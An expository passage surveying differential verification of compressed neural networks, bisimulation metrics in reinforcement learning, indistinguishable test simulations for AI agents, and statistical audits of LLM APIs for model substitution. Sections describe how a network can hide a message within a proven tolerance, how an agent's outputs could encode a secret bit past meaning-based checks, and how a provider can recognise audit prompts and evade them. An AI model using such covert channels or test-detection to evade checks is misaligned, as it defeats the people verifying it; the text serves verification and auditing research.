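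*NEURODIFF* (Paulsen, Wang and two co-authors, 2020) tightened these bounds in two ways. When a neuron may be on or off, ReluDiff often replaces a formula with two fixed numbers, whereas NeuroDiff keeps bounds that depend on the inputs. NeuroDiff also gives some neurons' differences their own variables, so that errors from the same neuron can partly cancel later. In the paper's example, analysing the networks separately gives [−21.83, 21.12] and ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56]. NeuroDiff's input-dependent bounds alone give [−1.97, 1.42], and adding the new variables gives [−1.65, 1.18].

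### Why no method is fast on every network

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case a single input on which the networks' outputs differ by more than ε. "Complete" means that no problem in coNP is harder. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem.

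Deciding whether any input makes a single network's output satisfy given linear conditions is already known to be hard. The proof constructs a second network by extending the first with a part that encodes the conditions. The two networks fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when some input makes the first network's output satisfy the conditions, so a fast test for ε-equivalence would also solve that hard problem quickly.

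The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each network is a linear function for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible on–off patterns. Many of these patterns never occur, and the theorem concerns only the worst case. Differential verification is often fast because the neurons in a compressed network usually resemble their counterparts in the original.

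When two networks have different structures, there may be no natural pairing. For such cases, the 2021 paper offers path enumeration, which divides the input region into pieces on which the first network is linear, divides these further until the second is linear too, and compares the two functions on each piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the paper recommends the differential approach for networks that differ only in the precision of their weights.

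### Results on small networks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had reduced from 32 to 16 bits. Forty-five of the networks belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. The other four recognise handwritten digits or classify a person's activity from smartphone sensors. The table compares ReluDiff with ReluVal, a tool for analysing single networks, and counts each unfinished problem as taking 30 minutes.

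| Task | Hidden neurons per network | ε | Proved by ReluDiff | Proved by ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300 | 0.05 | 123 of 142 in 13 h | 69 of 142 in 41 h |
| Digits, every pixel may change by 3 grey levels | 300 | 1 | 100 of 100 in 29 s | 47 of 100 in 27 h |
| Same, larger network | 1,024 | 1 | 100 of 100 in 78 s | 0 of 100 in 50 h |
| Same, largest network | 4,096 | 1 | 22 of 100 in 39 h | 0 of 100 in 50 h |
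| Activity | 500 | 0.25 | 100 of 100 in 29 s | 0 of 100 in 50 h |

ReluDiff also proved all 300 problems in which three pixels of a digit could take any value. In total it proved 745 of 842 problems, or 88%, while no competing tool proved more than 413. On one group of aircraft problems, ReluVal checked more than 66 million subregions and ReluDiff checked 66,000.

The aircraft networks score each action between −0.5 and 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.05 is fairly loose. Paulsen and Wang repeated these tests with a tolerance of 0.01. NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 problems in 4.6 hours, while an improved ReluDiff proved 91 in 27 hours. On the largest digit network, with 24 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 problems and the improved ReluDiff proved one.

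Cutting weights to 16 bits is a mild form of compression. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, also tested pruned networks, some of which were trained further. Their tool VeryDiff describes the possible differences with zonotopes, which are sets given by linear formulas in shared variables. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for single networks. VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases on aircraft networks, against 121 for α,β-CROWN, and in 352 cases on digit networks, against 175. But α,β-CROWN found more violations on the digit networks, 110 against 62. VeryDiff's advantage may also shrink as the two networks' weights diverge.

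Pruning also causes problems for *MUC-G4* (2025), a method that reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify the compressed one. Quantization mostly preserves which neurons are on, so these parts often remain valid. Pruning can change which neurons are on, and the search then takes more computation. The paper also acknowledges that the method's overall speed may be unsatisfactory.

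### Agreement where the original is confident

Top-1 equivalence usually fails on large input regions, although it seems the natural requirement for a network that classifies images. Pruning nearly always shifts the boundary between classes a little, and inputs close to the boundary then change class. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete, and found that differential verification slows the search for a proof. A small bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs does not help if the original network's top class may lead by almost nothing, because any change could then put another class first.

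They therefore require agreement only where the original is confident. Classifiers usually turn their scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function,

softmaxᵢ(z) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The compressed network g is δ-top-1 equivalent to the original f if both choose the same class whenever f is at least δ confident, where δ is at least ½. If class i has confidence δ or more, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so i's score is higher than each of theirs by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this lead is at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so by the lemma about leads, a proof that no score changes by more than 1.0 guarantees agreement.

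Teuber and colleagues applied this to networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On the cases both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. The proofs covered regions defined by the spread of the data, much larger than the neighbourhoods around individual inputs used in earlier work.

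Such a proof can guarantee very little if the confidence threshold is high. For three networks, both tools could guarantee agreement only where the original's confidence was at least 0.9999999. The guarantee also relies on the original's confidence being meaningful, which Teuber and colleagues assume.

### A change that random tests miss

Suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 1, and someone adds a single neuron that contributes 1000·ReLU(x − 0.9999) to its output. The old and new outputs are identical up to x = 0.9999, after which the difference rises to 0.1 at x = 1.

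A uniformly random test has a probability of 0.0001 of landing in the affected region, so 1,000 tests all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 95% chance of hitting it requires about 30,000 tests, or about 300 million if the change appears only when two inputs both exceed 0.9999.

Differential verification finds the exact bound in one pass. The new neuron's sum lies between −0.9999 and 0.0001, so its ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.0001, and multiplying by 1,000 gives a difference between 0 and 0.1. All other neurons are the same in both networks and add nothing to the difference. This proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.05, the input x = 1 is a counterexample.

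If all 1,000 tests agree, an analyst can make the weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of inputs are affected. This claim is true here, but an attacker who knows about the extra neuron can choose x = 1.

Some verification methods deliberately accept such rare exceptions. Li and colleagues require the two networks' outputs to differ by at most ε for at least a share γ of the inputs, because one rare failure may not justify rejecting an efficient network. The altered network meets this requirement with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9999. This guarantee may be acceptable for accidental faults if inputs occur about as often as the calculation assumes, but it offers little protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

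Their method computes a guaranteed share of inputs from bounds on the difference, without sampling, and handles pruned neurons by replacing them with zeros. The guaranteed share can be much lower than necessary. In one example, it is 23.6%, compared with 13.9% for an older technique, although the starting bounds already imply agreement on about 78% of inputs.

### If the original leaks

The original network, like the specification in Abadi and Gordon's authenticity property, may itself reveal the secret. Suppose a network that scores loan applications gives 0.8 to healthy applicants and 0.3 to otherwise identical applicants with a certain disease. A compressed version whose scores are within 0.01 of the original's reveals the disease just as clearly.

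If the original keeps the secret, the compressed network nearly does. For two inputs s and s′ that differ only in the secret,

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ |f(s) − f(s′)| + 2ε.

Therefore, if the original's output does not depend on the secret, the compressed network's output changes by at most 2ε when the secret changes. But the analyst has to prove separately that the original has this property.

Research on global robustness provides suitable tools because it compares two runs of one network. A network is globally robust if any two sufficiently similar inputs in a region produce similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's approach to this problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem by which run gives a neuron the higher value. On 817 problems, including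 some with networks that recognise traffic signs, this method solved more than methods that split on a neuron's value in a single run, though it can still fail to reach a verdict.

An analyst could adapt these tools to check confidentiality by keeping the public inputs equal in both runs and letting the confidential inputs vary freely. A bound on the output difference would then be an approximate form of noninterference.

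### Inputs outside the region

A proof that two networks are equivalent for inputs from 0 to 1 does not restrict how the compressed network behaves at 1.1. If the compressed network computes the original's output plus 1000·ReLU(x − 1), the two agree exactly from 0 to 1 but differ by 100 at x = 1.1.

Each region in the digit experiments contains less than one in 10¹²⁰⁰ of all possible images. An image has 784 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, and the proof lets each pixel vary by only three levels in either direction. Most images outside the regions are meaningless noise, but an attacker can still submit them. Confidence-based equivalence covers larger regions but leaves out every input on which the original network has low confidence, and an attacker can look for those inputs too.

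A system can close this gap by checking each input and rejecting those outside the proven region. This is practical for an aircraft controller with five inputs whose normal ranges are known, but much less so for a camera, because almost every new picture lies outside the small regions around the test images.

### Information inside the tolerance

Suppose a compressed network publishes one output to six decimals, and a proof guarantees that it is within 0.01 of the original's output. The published number can then take any of 20,001 values, from 0.01 below the original's output to 0.01 above it in steps of 0.000001. This is enough to carry a hidden message of log₂ 20,001 ≈ 14.3 bits, which someone with a copy of the original can read by subtracting the original's output from the published number.

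The receiver doesn't need the original network. A network can encode about 13.3 bits by setting the last four decimals of its output to any of 10,000 values, which changes the output by at most 0.005. Lampson's service could use the digits of a bill in the same way. The aircraft networks have five such outputs, so the tolerance leaves room for about 71 bits per input.

A feed-forward network keeps no record of earlier inputs, so the message can contain only confidential parts of the current input or data stored in the weights, such as training records. Each output can carry at most 14.3 bits, or about 1.8 kilobytes over 1,000 outputs. Ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to encode anything useful, but a supplier who wants to leak data can design the compressed network to use this capacity, and the proof of ε-equivalence will still succeed.

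Tightening the tolerance does little to prevent this, because halving ε removes only about one bit per output. Publishing fewer digits works better: if the system rounds the output to two decimals after the network computes it, at most three values remain possible, or about 1.6 bits.

If the system publishes only the winning class, a proof of top-1 equivalence guarantees that its output is the same with the compressed network as with the original for every input in the region the proof covers. Confidence-based equivalence still allows the compressed network to give any answer when the original's confidence is below δ.

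## A learned model that ignores whatever earns no reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards by trying out actions, which also affect the situations it faces later. Engineers often simplify the agent's task by using a form of bisimulation to merge situations that lead to the same rewards. This can save a lot of computation, but the comparison leaves out anything that earns no reward, including outputs that an outsider can read.

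The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). For each state s and action a, it gives a reward r(s, a) and a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward n steps in the future count γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward any policy can achieve from s.

In 2003, Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted probabilistic bisimulation to MDPs by also requiring that every action earn the same reward in both states. Merging bisimilar states gives a smaller MDP with the same optimal values.

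Exact equality causes the same problem here as with estimated coins. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) therefore replaces the bisimulation relation with a metric.

### The distance between two states

In its simplest form, the metric is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ·K(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

- The reward term is the difference between what action a earns immediately in the two states.
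- K is the Kantorovich distance between the distributions of next states. It is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, where moving an amount m from state u to state v costs m·d(u, v).
- The factor γ discounts differences that appear later.
- The maximum selects the action that brings out the largest difference, so two states are close only if they are close under every action.

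Suppose an action leaves a machine working with probability 0.9 from state s and 0.7 from state t, and otherwise breaks it. If the working and broken states are 5 apart, the Kantorovich distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.2 × 5 = 1, because turning one distribution into the other requires moving at least 0.2 of the probability over that distance. This distance falls to zero if the working and broken states are bisimilar, whereas the total variation distance is 0.2 however similar they are.

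The definition is circular because K depends on d. To compute d, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to the only solution.

For example, suppose states s and t each lead back to themselves and earn 0.5 and 0.6 per step, respectively. With γ = 0.9, the distances after successive rounds are 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, approaching 1, the solution of d = 0.1 + 0.9·d. If the rewards differed only in the first step, the distance would be 0.1.

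The metric comes with a guarantee about optimal values:

|V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

In the example, the values are 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, so they differ by exactly the distance.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, all values and distances are zero. Suppose the bound holds for n steps. With n + 1 steps left, an agent in t can copy the best action from s. Its immediate reward differs by at most the reward term. Moving an amount m of probability from u to v changes the expected later value by at most m·d(u, v), so the plan with the smallest total changes it by at most K. Adding the two bounds gives the bound for n + 1 steps.

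Ferns and colleagues weight the two terms, typically by 1 − γ and γ, which keeps distances between 0 and 1 when rewards are also in that range. Dividing their distances by 1 − γ gives the distances used here. Ferns and colleagues also bound the error from merging states that are close but not equivalent. If every state in a group lies within ε of one chosen member, merging the group changes optimal values by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

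### A secret in an unrewarded output

The guarantee concerns how much reward an agent can collect. It gives no protection against someone who watches an output that the reward ignores.

An office cleaning robot, for example, earns a reward of 1 for cleaning a dirty room, then goes to its dock, where it stays and earns nothing. It can also wait, which earns nothing and changes nothing. The robot has a status light visible from the street, and in some versions its software uses the light to show whether the burglar alarm is on.

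| State | Clean | Wait | Light while cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (ordinary software) | earns 1, leads to the dock | earns 0, stays in Q | off |
| A (leaking software, alarm on) | earns 1, leads to the dock | earns 0, stays in A | green |
| B (leaking software, alarm off) | earns 1, leads to the dock | earns 0, stays in B | red |

Cleaning earns the same reward in Q and A and leads to the same dock, so it contributes 0 to the distance between them. Waiting contributes 0 + 0.9·d(Q, A). The distance must therefore satisfy d = max(0, 0.9·d), and the only solution is 0. The same calculation gives 0 for A and B. All three states have the same optimal value, 1, as the guarantee requires. An abstraction based on the metric merges them, even though a burglar who sees a red light knows that the alarm is off.

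An analyst can fix the comparison by adding a term that equals 1 whenever the two lights differ. Cleaning now contributes 1, and the equation becomes d = max(1, 0.9·d), so any two of the three states are 1 apart. The value guarantee still holds, because the extra term can only increase distances. But the term needs enough weight, because if a different light counts for only 0.01 and the analyst merges states up to 0.05 apart, the three states are merged again.

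Discounting can hide a leak even when the comparison includes the light. If the robot shows the alarm state once, after 100 steps, the difference adds only 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 to the distance. Setting γ to 1 would count early and late leaks equally, but the equation may then have many solutions. If the comparison leaves out the light, waiting gives d = max(0, d), which every non-negative number satisfies.

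*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) resolves this by defining the distance as the value of a game, much like the matching game for ordinary bisimulation. A challenger picks an action, and a matcher responds and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger collects the reward differences at each step. The value of this game is the smallest non-negative solution of the equation, which is 0 for the robot without the light. With the light included, a single leak gives a distance of 1 however late it comes.

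Undiscounted distances can be infinite, however. The states that earn 0.5 and 0.6 forever are an example, because their difference never stops growing.

Zurek and colleagues also cover a "lax" metric, which lets the matcher respond with a different action. Two mirror-image rooms can then be at distance 0 if turning left in one corresponds to turning right in the other. This metric is useful for planning, but an observer who sees which way the robot turns can still tell the rooms apart.

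### Encoders trained to match the metric

Computing the metric for every pair of states is impossible when each state is a camera image. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead trained an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers z. The aim of their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), is that the distance between two such lists should equal the bisimulation distance between the states. Training repeatedly takes pairs of recorded steps i and j and reduces

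( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W )²,

where W is the distance between the next encodings that a second network predicts. W is a close relative of the Kantorovich distance, with a simple formula for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) predictions that this network makes. If two images have equal rewards and their predicted successors are 0.2 apart, the target distance is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. An encoder that places them 0.5 apart receives a penalty of 0.32² ≈ 0.10, and training moves them closer together.

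Zhang and colleagues wanted the encoder to discard everything irrelevant to control. They tested it on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background, and on a driving task with changing clouds and weather. DBC was much more robust to these distractions than methods that learn to reconstruct the whole image. More recent work has the same goal. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, trains a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) with a bisimulation loss that suppresses irrelevant visual features.

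Discarding information can help confidentiality. If the encoder gives A and B exactly the same encoding, a policy that receives only this encoding cannot base its actions on the alarm. But the encoder has no effect on a light that other software controls, and an engineer who inspects only the encoded states would not see a leak through that light.

Training rarely makes two encodings exactly equal, though, and a policy can respond to a difference of 0.001 as reliably as to a large one. The loss also uses only the actions the current policy takes, because a maximum over all actions is hard to compute for images. A difference that appears only under another action therefore doesn't affect the distance, although an attacker may be able to provoke that action.

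If the agent has not found any rewards yet, all reward differences are zero, and a useless encoder that gives every image the same encoding can reduce the loss to zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, traced such failures to rare rewards and a prediction model with too few constraints. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), reward-based encodings may also omit features that matter for control if the reward is not expressive enough. They suit a known task better than one that may change.

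A confidentiality claim depends on the learned distances being right, and good performance on the task does not show that they are. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods for learning these distances and noted that earlier evaluations looked mainly at the rewards the agents finally earned, which left the quality of the distances unclear.

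### Partitions that a solver has checked

In *Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024) present a method that also learns from samples but then verifies the result on every state. As in Hong and colleagues' search for automata, a learner proposes candidates and a solver returns counterexamples until it finds none. Each candidate is a decision tree that sorts states into classes, and the learner makes the tree deeper if the tree cannot fit the samples. For each class, the learner also fits a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state. If a run is going to leave the class, this number must fall with every step until the run leaves.

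One of their examples is a program that takes two whole numbers x and y and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From (6, 4) it goes to (2, 4) and then stops at (2, 2). From (3, −1) it goes to (4, −1), then (5, −1), and never stops. A partition into "finished" and "not finished" fails because it puts (6, 4) and (3, −1) in the same class, even though the program stops only from the first. The learner ends up with three classes: finished, unequal but both positive, and all other pairs. In the second class, x + y can be the ranking function because it falls with every subtraction. These three classes are enough to determine whether the program stops from any given pair, although there are infinitely many pairs.

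The 2024 method covers only deterministic systems. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends it to nondeterministic systems in which no state has more than a fixed number of possible next states. The prototype performed about as well as established tools on several standard problems, and better on properties that involve the choices open to the system as it runs.

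Training an encoder like DBC's only brings the distances close to their targets on the sampled pairs, and nobody checks the other pairs. A solver's check covers every state, but it only works for systems the solver can handle, such as programs with integer variables. The published examples are far simpler than systems that take camera images as input.

Verification also relies on the analyst to specify what the observer can see, through the choice of labels. The method never merges states with different labels, but if the analyst omits the colour of the robot's light, the solver can accept a partition that merges Q, A and B. Like weak bisimulation, the equivalence also ignores the number of steps between visible changes. It puts (6, 4) and (1000, 1) in the same class, although the first takes two subtractions and the second takes 999.

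### Simulated worlds that an agent cannot tell apart

In some uses of bisimulation, the AI agent is the observer and its surroundings are the system under comparison. Developers may want to test an agent in a simulation before releasing it, but a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied how far developers can simplify the simulation without the agent being able to notice, however capable it is.

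The comparison uses the agent's interface, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. Outcomes are everything the agent receives, including rewards. An agent inside one of two simulations with the same interface can't tell which one it is in, even if the simulations' internal states have nothing in common.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the agent chooses "continue", and pauses for one step when the agent chooses "stay". One version cycles through four states, but two are enough, because opposite states of the cycle behave identically.

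A designer can simplify any simulation by merging all histories of actions and outcomes after which the future has the same probabilities, whatever the agent does next. The result is called the ε-transducer. Rosas and colleagues proved that every simulation whose state an agent could work out from its own history reduces to the ε-transducer. Other simulations can be smaller still if the designer allows negative "probabilities" in the internal calculations, but their states are harder to interpret.

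These results assume exact equality. Cifuentes asked whether two simulations with nearly the same interface also have nearly the same minimal form. They need not if the models are unrestricted. They do for the models with negative "probabilities", where the error grows in proportion to the difference in behaviour if that difference is small enough. They also do, under mild extra conditions, for models whose next state is determined by the current state, action and outcome.

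A simulation can be perfect for the agent but inadequate for its testers. If the cleaning robot cannot perceive its own status light, the light is not part of its interface, and the smallest simulation leaves it out. Testers using that simulation would never see the light signal an alarm, so they have to add the outputs that people can see.

### Observers with limited memory and time

Rosas and colleagues put no limit on the agent's abilities. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) limits observers to at most m memory states and T steps of interaction. It defines the distance between two systems as the largest difference that any such observer can produce in the distribution of what it sees.

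Suppose a terminal shows a random digit from 0 to 9, then asks for that digit and displays a secret bit if the answer is right. An observer with m memory states can give at most m different answers, so it succeeds for at most m of the ten digits. The distance between a terminal with secret 0 and one with secret 1 is therefore 0.1 for an observer with one memory state and 1 for an observer with ten. A guarantee for observers with few memory states can fail completely for observers with more, and no guarantee of this kind covers a leak after step T.

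Nixon proved that merging all histories that these observers cannot distinguish gives a unique smallest model. Unlike an abstraction based on rewards, this model preserves everything the observers can see, including the robot's light if it is visible to them. If the merged histories are only within ε of each other, expected rewards change by at most L·T·ε, where L measures how strongly the reward depends on what the observer sees. With L = 1, T = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1.

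The bound is useless when the reward depends on something hidden. In the standard Tiger problem, an agent chooses between two doors and loses 100 points if it opens the one with a tiger behind it. The observations do not directly show where the tiger is, and L can be as high as 110. Nixon confirmed the exact results on small examples. The larger experiments use a simpler class of observers, and Nixon presents them as exploratory.

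### Consistency in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually have no reward for each step, so a bisimulation metric for them needs a term that doesn't depend on reward. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares the meanings of two actions. Another model judges how the actions relate, and the difference is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise.

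Recursive semantic divergence (RSD) is the expected discounted sum of these differences over two independent runs of the same agent from the same state. An agent that always does the same thing scores 0. If the score is U, the probability that two runs differ by a total of δ or more is at most U/δ. For example, with a score of 0.2, the chance of a total difference of 1 or more is at most 20%. This bound holds for the exact score, but in practice a neural network estimates the score from recorded runs.

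Abichandani and colleagues used the estimate as a reward for further training on two benchmarks for agents that use software tools. The variation between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 30.9% on one benchmark and 50.5% on the other. Progress on the tasks improved in all eight.

An agent that reveals a password in every run is consistent, so consistency does not guarantee confidentiality. A test for leaks would have to compare runs with different passwords, and comparing only the meanings of the outputs would still miss some leaks. "Your order has shipped" and "We have shipped your order" imply each other, so their difference in meaning is 0. An agent that chooses between two such phrasings according to a secret bit reveals one bit per message to anyone who knows the code.

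## A language model tested through its interface

An analyst who has the weights of two neural networks can try to prove that their outputs stay close. Most customers of a large language model don't have its weights. They send text to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API), pay for each request and get text back.

Many providers sell access to the same open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. A provider can save money by answering some requests with a compressed version of the advertised model or with a smaller model. A customer who suspects this has to judge from inputs and outputs alone, on a limited budget, whether the model behind the API is behaviourally equivalent to the advertised one.

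A single response rarely settles the question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same model on the same prompt therefore usually produce different texts, so the customer has to compare distributions.

### Comparing two samples of text

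Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: given two samples, decide whether they come from the same distribution. The customer collects several responses to each prompt from the API (sample A) and as many from a trusted copy of the published weights (sample B). A function called a kernel measures how similar two responses are. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which both have the same token. If S(A, B) is the average similarity between a response from A and one from B, the distance between the samples is

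D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2·S(A, B),

where S(A, A) and S(B, B) leave out comparisons of a response with itself. This estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose the API returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran", and the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran". The two API responses agree in two word positions, as do the two trusted responses. An API response and a trusted response agree in one position or none, 0.5 on average. The distance is the sum of the agreement within each pair minus twice the average agreement between the pairs, which is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

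A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a distance this large. It pools the responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two new samples and computes the distance for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the original. The four sentences can be split into pairs in three ways, with distances of 3, 0 and −3, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest p-value four responses can give, so they are too few to rule out chance. Ten responses from each side allow 92,378 splits.

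If the customer flags a provider whenever the p-value is below 0.05, an honest provider faces at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test's power is the probability that it flags a model that differs. In simulations with 25 prompts and 250 responses from each side, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. Power was much lower against versions stored in 16 bits instead of 32. The test always detected swaps between different models, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

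The kernel also misses correlations between positions, because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no", and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", each with equal probability. In both models, each position is "yes" half the time, so the true distance under this kernel is zero and no number of samples will distinguish them. A model that encodes a secret bit in whether its two words match would pass this test.

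### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models across nine commercial providers. This gave them 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. To be lenient, they accepted an endpoint if it matched the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, but eleven still failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

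All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their responses seemed less varied than those of the reference model. Its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But a failed test does not identify the cause, which could be compression, a wrongly implemented setting or another model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that affect the output.

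All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded the company, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Compressed models and honest differences

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to models compressed to 8 bits and got much weaker results. On the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is about what flagging 5% of all providers at random would achieve.

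The test did better on models with 70 billion parameters, but its power again fell to about 5% when the two versions were mixed and only 20% of the responses came from the compressed model. Mixing works so well because the distance is defined as a squared quantity. If a provider substitutes a share ρ of its responses, the difference between the distributions is multiplied by ρ, and the distance by ρ². At 20% substitution, only 4% of the original distance remains.

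Cai and colleagues also point out that honest deployments of the same model can differ greatly, even at reputable providers, because companies run it on different software. They tried to avoid randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. In 100 queries, the providers' responses still never exactly matched those from a local copy.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. If it detects a known benchmark question or the same prompt repeated ten times, it can send those requests to the genuine model and answer all other requests with the cheap one.

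### Ranking one response against a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that sends ordinary user prompts, each only once, so that it is harder to recognise as a test.

1. The customer sends a prompt to the API and receives one response.
2. A local copy of the advertised model produces 100 responses to the same prompt.
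3. The local copy scores all 101 responses by how far down its own list of likely tokens each chosen token was. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. The customer notes what share of the local responses score lower than the API's response.

If the API and local models are the same, the API's response is equally likely to take any rank among the local responses, so over many prompts its rank, expressed as a fraction, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The customer flags the provider if the ranks are not evenly spread.

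Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a limit of 100 API requests. The table gives each test's average power over all substitution rates, from no responses replaced to all of them. A useless test scores about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
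| Llama, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit compression, which supports Cai and colleagues' more pessimistic result. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden instruction that removes a model's safety restrictions, with average power above 0.75 in every case.

The rank-based test is less sensitive to formatting than Model Equality Testing. One provider of Mistral left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one place, and Model Equality Testing flagged the provider in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the provider in only 21% of trials.

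### Allowing for honest settings

Providers choose temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden default instructions, usually without documenting them. An honest endpoint can therefore differ harmlessly from the customer's local copy. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. It assumes that a provider's settings shift all responses together, while occasional substitution adds individual responses that stand out.

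The test measures each response's surprisal, which is higher the less probable its tokens are under the advertised model. It subtracts the surprisal expected of the model's own text and divides by the standard deviation. A response with a surprisal of 60, where 42 is expected and the standard deviation is 5, scores 3.6. The test then picks the temperature at which the positive and negative scores in the whole batch cancel out, and counts the responses that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than genuine copies of the model produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible settings.

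The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints presumed honest. With 200 requests, its power to detect 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. The two earlier tests, calibrated to tolerate the same settings, had no power at that level of substitution. The company adapted the earlier tests itself and at first gave Model Equality Testing only two responses per prompt, but a separate check with ten per prompt still found zero power, even at 25% substitution. Much of what the earlier tests detected may therefore have been differences that honest providers also produce.

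*API-TAIL* also reports that the test never detected 10% substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with ordinary user settings. When another provider served that release, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time.

Other tests don't need the weights, so they can cover closed models. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API, using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by patterns in their one-token answers, such as which "random" numbers they produce most often.

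These fingerprints can also flag a change in settings when the model is the same. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a slight change of temperature in only 8%, but it flagged a change in the amount of reasoning in 61%.

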